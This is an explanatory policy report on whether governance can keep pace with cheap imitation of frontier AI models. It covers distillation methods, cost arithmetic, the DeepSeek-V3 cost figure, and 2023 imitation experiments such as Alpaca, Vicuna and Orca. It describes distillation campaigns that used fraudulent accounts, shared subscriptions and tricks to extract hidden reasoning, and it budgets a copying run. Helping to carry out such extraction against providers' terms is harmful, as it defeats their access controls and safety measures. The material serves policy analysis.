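# Can governance keep pace when imitating a frontier model costs almost nothing?

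## What model imitation is and which controls it could weaken

Model imitation means training an AI model on the answers of a model someone else owns, to match that model's abilities. The imitating developer sends questions to the stronger model, as any customer might, and saves the replies as training data. According to Anthropic's announcement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

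Much government policy on advanced AI assumes that a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is very expensive to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. If an outsider could reach similar abilities by copying an existing model for a small fraction of that sum, rules aimed at a handful of rich developers would not cover that outsider. How far copying can go depends on which parts of the development work it replaces.

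### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training, which is by far the largest. The model processes an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task.

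Fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same arithmetic on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. For models that solve hard problems, many examples include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes the final answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy. Each attempt receives a numerical score, and training raises the model's average score. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The attempts must be the model's own, which matters for imitation.

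*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute that publishes its data and code along with the weights. Training the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. About 47 of those days went to pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens and two shorter phases on better and longer texts. The remaining nine included fine-tuning on some 2.25 million examples and about five days of reinforcement learning. The team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the model's score on a 2025 competition-mathematics test rose from 72.5 to 78.1 per cent. Olmo 3 is far smaller than a frontier model, so the exact proportions will not carry over, but anyone who starts from a published base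 model skips the stages that took 47 days here.

### Where a teacher's outputs can enter

Distillation is the general term for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the idea to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to compress the knowledge of several large models into one. They trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities instead of only its best answer. For example, the teacher might give a photograph a 30% probability of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. The student learns from these probabilities that dogs look a lot like cats and very little like cars, which the label "dog" alone would not convey.

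For language models, the same method works token by token. If p(w) is the teacher's probability that the next token is w, and q(w) is the student's, training lowers −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Outsiders can seldom do this with a closed model, because they reach it through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns replies, and the API does not return the full list of probabilities. They can still treat the teacher's text as the correct answer, which amounts to setting p(w) to 1 for the token the teacher chose and to 0 for all others. This gives the student less information per token but needs only the text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation is this second kind, and that "synthetic data" would describe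 it better.

Developers most often use a teacher's text as examples for the student model to copy during fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 team had two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write the reasoning traces for its examples. Open-weight models have public weights, so anyone can run or alter them. Makers of closed models usually hide their models' traces because the traces are such good training material. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks that fine-tuning data would be very hard to train on without traces.

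A teacher model can also filter data that came from elsewhere. For one set of programming problems, the Olmo 3 team collected up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B, then discarded those that failed tests written by GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 wrote none of the answers, but it affected which ones the student was trained on. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, describes a more indirect case, in which a developer uses GPT outputs to build a small program that converts PDFs to text, runs it on many documents, and trains a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether that model is "distilled from GPT", and there is no agreed answer.

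The third method is to have a strong model grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that checking "1 + 2 = 3" takes little ability, whereas judging whether someone has translated an entire program into another programming language without breaking it takes a great deal. Lambert doubts that imitators gain much from this method, because grading by model is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use at the volume reinforcement learning requires.

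Grades still address a weakness of copied examples. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from an AI company, compares copying to watching a grandmaster whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. A coach who marks the novice's own moves is more useful. Developers now routinely use this kind of grading with models they control. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its V4 model by training a separate expert model for each field and then having the experts grade a single student token by token, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts. This method requires the teacher's probabilities for every token the student writes, so it suits a developer who has the teacher's weights. A customer using an API has mostly text to work with and must also pay for the student's practice.

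### Imitation, open weights and theft

Public argument about distillation often runs together four practices that differ in what the developer ends up holding and in who agreed to it.

Authorised distillation is ordinary engineering. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The owner of the model being distilled, called the teacher, can use its internal workings as well as the text it produces. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also counts distillation from an open model as authorised if the model's licence permits it.

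Imitation through an API generally lacks that consent. The large US providers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so an imitator breaks a contract. For years the providers hardly enforced this term, and US firms were among those that ignored it. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, he answered "Partly." The Frontier Model Forum worries that an imitator may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures.

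Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can run, alter or fine-tune it directly, so they have no need to imitate it. Open-weight models are also convenient to distil from. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for instance, are largely distilled from Chinese ones. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled abilities from a closed US model, other Chinese developers can distil freely from the resulting model, and the US provider cannot stop them by closing accounts.

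Stealing a model's weights is different from imitating the model. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who gets that file has all of the model's abilities at once, without needing a research team or months of training, and can modify the model freely.

An imitator trains a student model on a frontier model's answers, without access to the frontier model's weights. The student has its own weights, which come from its own base model and training, and it can learn only what appears in the answers to the questions the imitator asked. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development, but it works only as part of a larger training process and cannot be used to "steal" a model wholesale. A thief who takes the weights matches the victim immediately, while an imitation model may be anywhere from useless to nearly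 equal, and testing is the only way to find out. But the guards and cybersecurity that protect a weights file do nothing to stop imitation.

People disagree about whether distillation is theft. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". Toner says recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Lambert would blame the methods used to gain access, such as false identities and tricks that make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, and would call those jailbreaking or abuse. Although the legal label is unsettled, the technical difference between distilling a model and stealing it is clear enough, and it determines which defences could work.

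### Two families of control

The leading compute-based control is the US limit on exports of advanced chips to China, which CNAS credits with leaving China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. Another is the training-compute threshold, which imposes a legal duty on developers once they have used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. These controls depend on two assumptions: that a capable model takes a vast amount of computation, and that whoever wants one must supply most of it. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories, so a government can count or withhold them.

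Access-based controls limit who may use a model or what they may take from it. Anthropic, for example, bars customers in certain regions from using Claude. These controls are based on the assumption that people the provider turns away cannot cheaply build an equivalent model, and that approved customers do not take enough from the original to build one either.

Imitation strains the assumptions about both compute and access. The teacher model runs on the provider's chips, so the imitator needs fewer of its own. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and notes that gaining access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. The answers a provider sells are themselves the training material, so the provider cannot withhold that material while selling them.

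Imitation does not necessarily make either family of controls useless. CNAS, which regards imitation as a serious threat, still wants tighter chip controls, because an imitator needs computing power to train on the data it has collected and to run the finished model for its users. Reinforcement learning adds to that need, since most of its computation goes into the student's own attempts, which a teacher cannot make for it. Distillation also requires an existing teacher, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the frontier, although it can speed the spread of advanced abilities, even from closed models. That is probably right as a rule, though students do sometimes overtake their teachers. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, from which he believes the company had distilled it. A control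 that only delays followers may still be worth having if the delay is long enough.

Biology went through a similar change earlier, when the price of gene synthesis (making DNA or RNA to a customer's chosen sequence) collapsed. It became much cheaper to obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without a sample from a guarded laboratory. Nobody could push the price back up, so many sellers began to check what customers ordered and who was ordering it, a practice known as provider screening. This may be a useful precedent for sellers of AI models, who also receive orders one at a time and can inspect them.

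*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. A clean experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot run it at full scale because, as CNAS notes, they lack access to the starting model, its private training data and the copied outputs, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller experiments, company records and comparisons between published models. It has to show how good the copies are, including on tasks that nobody trained them to copy, and what they cost in full, counting the base model, failed runs and reinforcement learning as well as a cheap final round of fine-tuning. It also has to show which controls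 still bind a developer who is free to imitate.

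## What copying a model costs, in theory and in arithmetic

The price of a copy depends on how much the student model can learn from each answer and how capable it was before the copying began. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from their target.

### The distillation loss

A model first computes a raw score for every possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the student's score for answer w, the probability is

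q(w) = exp(z(w)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(v)/T)

The sum runs over all possible answers v, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even by shifting probability from likely answers to unlikely ones.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on a weighted sum of two losses:

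L = a · T² · [−Σ p_T(w) log q_T(w)] + b · [−log q₁(c)]

- p_T(w) is the teacher's probability for answer w at temperature T.
- q_T(w) is the student's probability for the same answer at the same temperature.
- c is the correct answer in the original data, and q₁(c) is the student's probability for it at temperature 1.
- a and b are weights. The best results generally came with b much smaller than a.

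The factor T² keeps the relative weight of the two losses steady as the temperature changes. At high temperatures, the training signal from the teacher's probabilities shrinks as 1/T², partly because the scores are divided by T and partly because flattened probabilities differ less from one another.

Temperature matters because a good teacher model usually gives nearly all the probability to one answer. A model that reads handwritten digits might give an image of a 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Those probabilities reflect how that 2 is drawn, but they are too small to influence training. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only choices, a temperature of 20 would turn the probabilities into 54, 27 and 19 per cent, which are large enough for a student model to learn from.

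Hinton and colleagues tested this on a standard set of digit images. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they raised its score for "3" by a fixed amount, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

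For a customer who buys only text through an API, the loss reduces to −log q₁(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 40. A student trained on the probabilities gets this split from a single example, whereas one trained only on text would need about 100 samples at the same position to estimate it to within roughly five percentage points. It would need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million token once. Long passages hardly ever repeat, so the student has to estimate the split from similar passages.

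Training on the teacher's text still moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities on average, but with more noise than training on the probabilities themselves. The imitator can therefore make up for much of the missing information by buying more text.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

Another weakness of copied answers is that they train a student model to continue the teacher's text but not its own, and more text only partly fixes this. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a student working alone has to continue from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines illustrates the problem by comparing the student to a novice who watches a grandmaster.

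Suppose a student model picks a wrong token once in 10,000 while its text still resembles the teacher's. Suppose also, as a worst case, that every token after the first wrong one is wrong too. About 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers would then contain no error. The rest would go wrong about halfway through on average, so the mean across all answers would be about 48 wrong tokens. Doubling the length would raise the mean to about 187, nearly four times as many. If the student continued its own flawed text as reliably as it continues the teacher's, the mean for 1,000 tokens would be 0.1.

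Real student models recover from many errors, so 48 is an upper bound. But reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, so even a rare error can do a lot of damage.

Training a student model on its own attempts targets the mistakes it makes. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability p(w) it would give each token the student chose. Training then lowers the average of log q(w) − log p(w), where q(w) is the student's probability for the same token. That difference is large wherever the student gave a high probability to a token to which the teacher gives a low one.

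An API customer usually cannot obtain p(w). One substitute is to send the student's half-finished attempt to the teacher and pay for a corrected continuation, but the student's mistakes change as it improves, so the customer has to buy new corrections after every round.

The other substitute is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which needs no teacher model but takes far more computing power than copying. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost for one Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, as about $530,000 for three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

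### How student quality depends on the teacher

Researchers plan expensive training runs using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives such a formula for students. The team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (weights) on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities.

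The loss here is the average of −log(probability) for the actual next token in text the model has not trained on, so lower is better. The predicted loss of a student is

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where

g = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the team fitted to its experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent.

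The part in round brackets falls as the student gets bigger or trains on more data, so a very large student with unlimited data ends up at the teacher's loss. The formula does not allow a lower loss than that, though in some runs the student did better than its teacher. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss.

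A better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term but increases g. Invented numbers show how a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose that for some student the second term equals 4/L_T². A teacher with a loss of 3 then gives a student loss of 3.44, a teacher with a loss of 2 gives 3.00, and a teacher with a loss of 1.5 gives 3.28. Busbridge and colleagues measured this effect, known as the capacity gap, in real models. As the teacher improved, the student's probabilities matched the teacher's less and less closely, until the mismatch raised the student's loss by more than the better teacher lowered it. The effect depends on the difference in how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one cause of that.

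Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on who pays for what. In the usual approximation, the total number of operations is

6 · N · D + 2 · N_T · D + 6 · N_T · D_T

The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher to produce its predictions, and training the teacher, whose size and training data are N_T and D_T. If the developer has to spend compute on all three and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the better model. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better model up to a certain amount of student training, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does better, because a student with enough data no longer needs an imperfect teacher's predictions.

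An imitator does well in this accounting because somebody else has trained the teacher, and the API price covers the cost of running it. The fitted constants are less useful here, because Busbridge and colleagues studied pre-training with full probabilities, whereas API imitators mostly fine-tune on text.

The warning about strong teachers does seem to apply here too. Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's text unexpectedly makes the student model worse, and he describes working out what helps as a research problem. An imitator should therefore expect to pay for several attempts.

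### The bill for a 32-billion-parameter student

To show where the money goes, this example uses a student model with 32 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of teacher text. The token count comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model with 800,000 examples, and Epoch AI estimates about 5,000 tokens for each, which gives the 4 billion. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) assumes only 750 tokens each for the same examples, or 0.6 billion in total. Epoch AI's figure seems more realistic for long reasoning traces, and it is also more cautious because it makes copying look more expensive.

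Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model. Four billion tokens cost $160,000 at that rate, or $80,000 at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait. If each question is 500 tokens long, the 800,000 questions add about $3,000. The same order would cost $200,000 at the standard rate listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These sums buy only the text the provider shows, which usually excludes the full reasoning trace.

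**Fine-tuning.** Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two to compute a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. One pass over the data therefore needs 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Wani and colleagues assume that training achieves 38 per cent of that, so the pass takes about 560 chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $3.92 an hour for November 2026, which brings the cost to about $2,200.

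Real projects cost more than this. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) before settling on one. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took almost 37,000 chip-hours, or about $145,000 at the same rental price. These trials used a larger set of examples than the one here. Even so, an imitator that already has a base model could buy the data and run a comparable set of trials for roughly $300,000.

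Suppose the student's base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is between the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3 and the 36 trillion used for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The same formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,500 times the fine-tuning compute. That is 2.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $9.9 million. Olmo 3's pre-training suggests that this estimate is low. It took 47 days on 1,024 chips to cover about 6.1 trillion tokens, and at that pace 18 trillion would cost about $13 million. Neither estimate includes salaries, experiments or collecting the text.

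Fine-tuning and 4 billion teacher tokens together cost less than 2 per cent as much as training the base model. A developer who downloads an open-weight base model pays only for the fine-tuning and the tokens. A legal threshold that counted only the fine-tuning would miss nearly all the computing used to make the finished model.

Some striking claims about how little compute it takes to copy a model leave out the compute used to train the base model. Wani and colleagues calculate that distilling DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B took 622 chip-hours, against 1.26 million for Qwen3-8B, and conclude that distillation was over 2,000 times more efficient. But the distilled model started from the Qwen3-8B base, so producing it took the 1.26 million chip-hours plus the 622.

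The proportions are different for larger campaigns. Lambert estimates that two Chinese companies together may have taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. The table applies the prices above to a 32-billion-parameter student.

| Teacher tokens | Fable 5.2, standard price | Fable 5.2, half price | Sonnet 5.5, half price | One fine-tuning pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $160,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $2,200 |
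| 150 billion | $6 million | $3 million | $750,000 | $83,000 |
| 400 billion | $16 million | $8 million | $2 million | $220,000 |

At the standard price, 400 billion tokens of the teacher's text cost more than the base model. Copying on this scale is expensive, but it still costs far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system from scratch.

Actual imitators may pay less than the listed prices. In a 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe developers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Prices also fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version at $50 per million output tokens, a quarter more than the current price.

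None of these sums would pay for a frontier model. Wani and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which is 11 times the compute of the base model in this example. Distillation can make up part of such a difference. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that copying could let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Savings on a narrow set of tasks can be much larger. The results of the cheap route therefore depend heavily on the quality of the best published base model.

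### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known price in this debate, $5.576 million, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, training on longer texts took 119,000, and everything after that took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek's count of chip-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's published size and training data to estimate that the run took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The run followed the usual relation between size, data and compute.

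DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers one successful run. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, training methods and data. The omission is probably large. Epoch AI found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek did the same, its experiments alone would more than double the bill. Ettinger and colleagues cite the $5.576 million as an example of how developers usually report costs. For Olmo 3, they published elapsed time instead, to show the days spent on trials, evaluation and hardware trouble.

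NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by distilling US models. The Next Web reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory's allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment.

The advisory does not state how much data went into V3 or what it cost. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as teachers, but both came out in the second half of 2025, after DeepSeek published its cost figure in December 2024. Their outputs could have gone into later updates of V3, but not into the training run that figure covers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

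DeepSeek's technical report allows a rough estimate of what purchased data might have cost. It gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens of pre-training. At that rate, the 5,000 chip-hours used after pre-training would cover one pass over about 28 billion tokens. If a teacher model had written all of them, they would cost $1.1 million at the current standard price of Fable 5.2. DeepSeek could have paid more if it discarded much of what it bought or also used teacher text in pre-training. Even so, the omitted experiments probably cost more than any omitted data.

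The agencies may instead mean what the US companies spent developing the teachers. That sum would be far larger, but a buyer's accounts do not normally include a supplier's research budget. It matters for a different question, which is whether a developer with no access to US models could have built V3 for the same money. The answer depends on how much V3 gained from its teachers, which the advisory does not measure.

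## What the first experiments on copying ChatGPT found

The first well-known experiments on imitation date from 2023, and later results have changed what we know about it. The student models were small and trained mostly on short answers, and the teacher models did not yet write long reasoning traces. The experiments showed how easily a copy can look better than it is. They also led to two opposite beliefs, that imitation is nearly free and that it does not work.

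### Alpaca and Vicuna

Both models that caused the alarm started from LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on advanced models.

A month later, a Stanford team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to make *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Five team members then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The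 team warned that this test was small and that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

A group of students and academics at five universities followed with Vicuna at the end of March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so they paid nothing for ChatGPT's responses. Training took a day and cost about $300, not including the 135,000 chip-hours Meta had spent on the base model.

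The group had GPT-4 score each model's answers to 80 questions, with up to 10 points per answer. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which is the basis for the claim in the announcement's title that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT quality". The asterisk pointed to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 also marked generously, giving 513 of a possible 800 points to LLaMA-13B, which had not been fine-tuned.

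Many readers overlooked the asterisk in the Vicuna announcement. In May 2023, Patel and Ahmad published *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a leaked memo by a Google researcher who thought open models were about to overtake both companies. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that its chart of open models catching up was adapted from the Vicuna announcement, so part of its case rested on scores given by GPT-4. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed Alpaca as an example of ChatGPT's abilities spreading within about three months.

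### More imitation data or a better base model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), first released in May 2023, tested whether such copies were really close to ChatGPT. The UC Berkeley team trained students from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their broad training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

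About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but kept rising with larger base models. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the ratings did not cover coding, one of the imitation models' weak areas.

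Tests with fixed answers gave a much worse picture. The team used four:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects
- Natural Questions, which asks for short facts found in Wikipedia
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

As the amount of imitation data grew, scores on all four stayed roughly flat or fell. As the base model grew, they rose.

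Gudibande and colleagues argue that this happens because a model acquires nearly all its facts and skills during initial training, and light fine-tuning only makes it better at drawing on them. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set. Imitation can even do harm when the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, because it trains the student to guess confidently.

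*LIMA* (2023), published the same month, calls a similar idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model which format to use when interacting with users, so a small number of examples should be enough. LIMA's training set had only 1,000 examples.

### Why the raters were fooled

The students picked up ChatGPT's style quickly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13 per cent of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 per cent of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83 per cent of the time. GPT-4 judged 57 per cent of the original model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 99 per cent after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data.

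In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the student how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both gave an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. A rater who did not know the subject would have had to look up each item to notice the difference.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this weakness by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of its answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the grammar and the number of false facts. One wrong answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The ratings imply that crowd workers would choose a 100-word answer with several major errors over a correct 50-word answer about 58 per cent of the time. Raters with master's degrees would choose the correct short answer about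 69 per cent of the time, although they judged only a small sample of the pairs.

Using a model as the judge does not solve the problem. GPT-4 rated the short correct answers above the badly wrong ones, but it rated long answers with several minor errors above both. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's preferences among their 13-billion-parameter students had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in each student's answers. They doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting words, but a score that tracks length and variety so closely is weak evidence of ability. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that newer judges favour jargon and vague statements more than people do.

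Comparing public votes with test scores shows the same difference between style and substance. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists models' MMLU scores and their ratings from 42,000 votes by users who compared anonymous chatbots. The ratings imply that LLaMA-13B would win about 15 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and that Vicuna-13B would win about 40 per cent. In rating points, Vicuna had closed 77 per cent of the gap between LLaMA, its base model, and GPT-3.5-turbo. On MMLU it had closed only 22 per cent, scoring 52.1 against 47.0 for LLaMA and 70.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

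### Copying one task or copying everything

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students to copy ChatGPT on a single task, and this worked much better. For factual questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 new questions and answers like those in Natural Questions. For the other task, they had it summarise 200,000 passages. The table shows the percentage of factual questions answered correctly, and a score for how many words a news summary shares with one written by a person.

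| Model | Training data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | single task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | single task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, training on 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT, while training on the much larger broad set made the model worse. Part of the targeted gain may come from learning what kind of answer scores well on the test, because the team modeled the examples on questions from the test's validation set.

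The contrast is weaker for summaries. The smaller student gained nearly as much from broad data as from targeted data, probably because a summary depends on the text the model is given and needs few remembered facts.

The single-task result is more worrying for policy because someone who wants one particular ability can spend their whole budget on it, without reproducing everything else a frontier model can do. However, the tasks were easy, so the result does not show that a small student model could copy a frontier model's ability at a difficult one.

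### Training on explanations

In June 2023, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of 12 fine-tuning datasets, which they had carried out at the same time as the Berkeley work. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each and found that the choice of dataset mattered a great deal. ShareGPT conversations raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.5 to 27.0 per cent, while Alpaca's examples lowered it to 9.5. Gudibande and colleagues had seen no such gain from a mixture similar to the ShareGPT set, and neither paper establishes why the results differ.

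The best single dataset for mathematics brought the score to 40.0 and contained no imitation data, only existing problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation data could bring significant improvements if it covered a wide range of skills. But their 65-billion-parameter student, trained on a mixture of human and GPT-written examples, was still far behind ChatGPT. It scored 59 per cent on GSM8K against ChatGPT's 76, and 49 per cent on a coding test against 88.

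Microsoft researchers used worked solutions to train Orca, a 13-billion-parameter imitation model built on LLaMA, which they also described in June 2023. They argued that a bare answer doesn't show a student model how its teacher reached it, so they told the teachers, ChatGPT and GPT-4, to reason step by step and justify their answers. They collected about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about the same as ChatGPT. On professional and academic exams, such as the LSAT, it came within about four points of ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored well above Orca on both.

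Orca's results countered the objection that imitators learn only style, because a confident tone doesn't raise scores on a reasoning test. But they did not show that explanations alone caused the improvement. The researchers also used roughly 70 times as many examples as the Berkeley team's broad set contained, and they took their questions from a collection of academic tasks, which resembles the tests more than everyday chat does. They also tested ChatGPT without prompting it to reason step by step, which probably lowered its scores.

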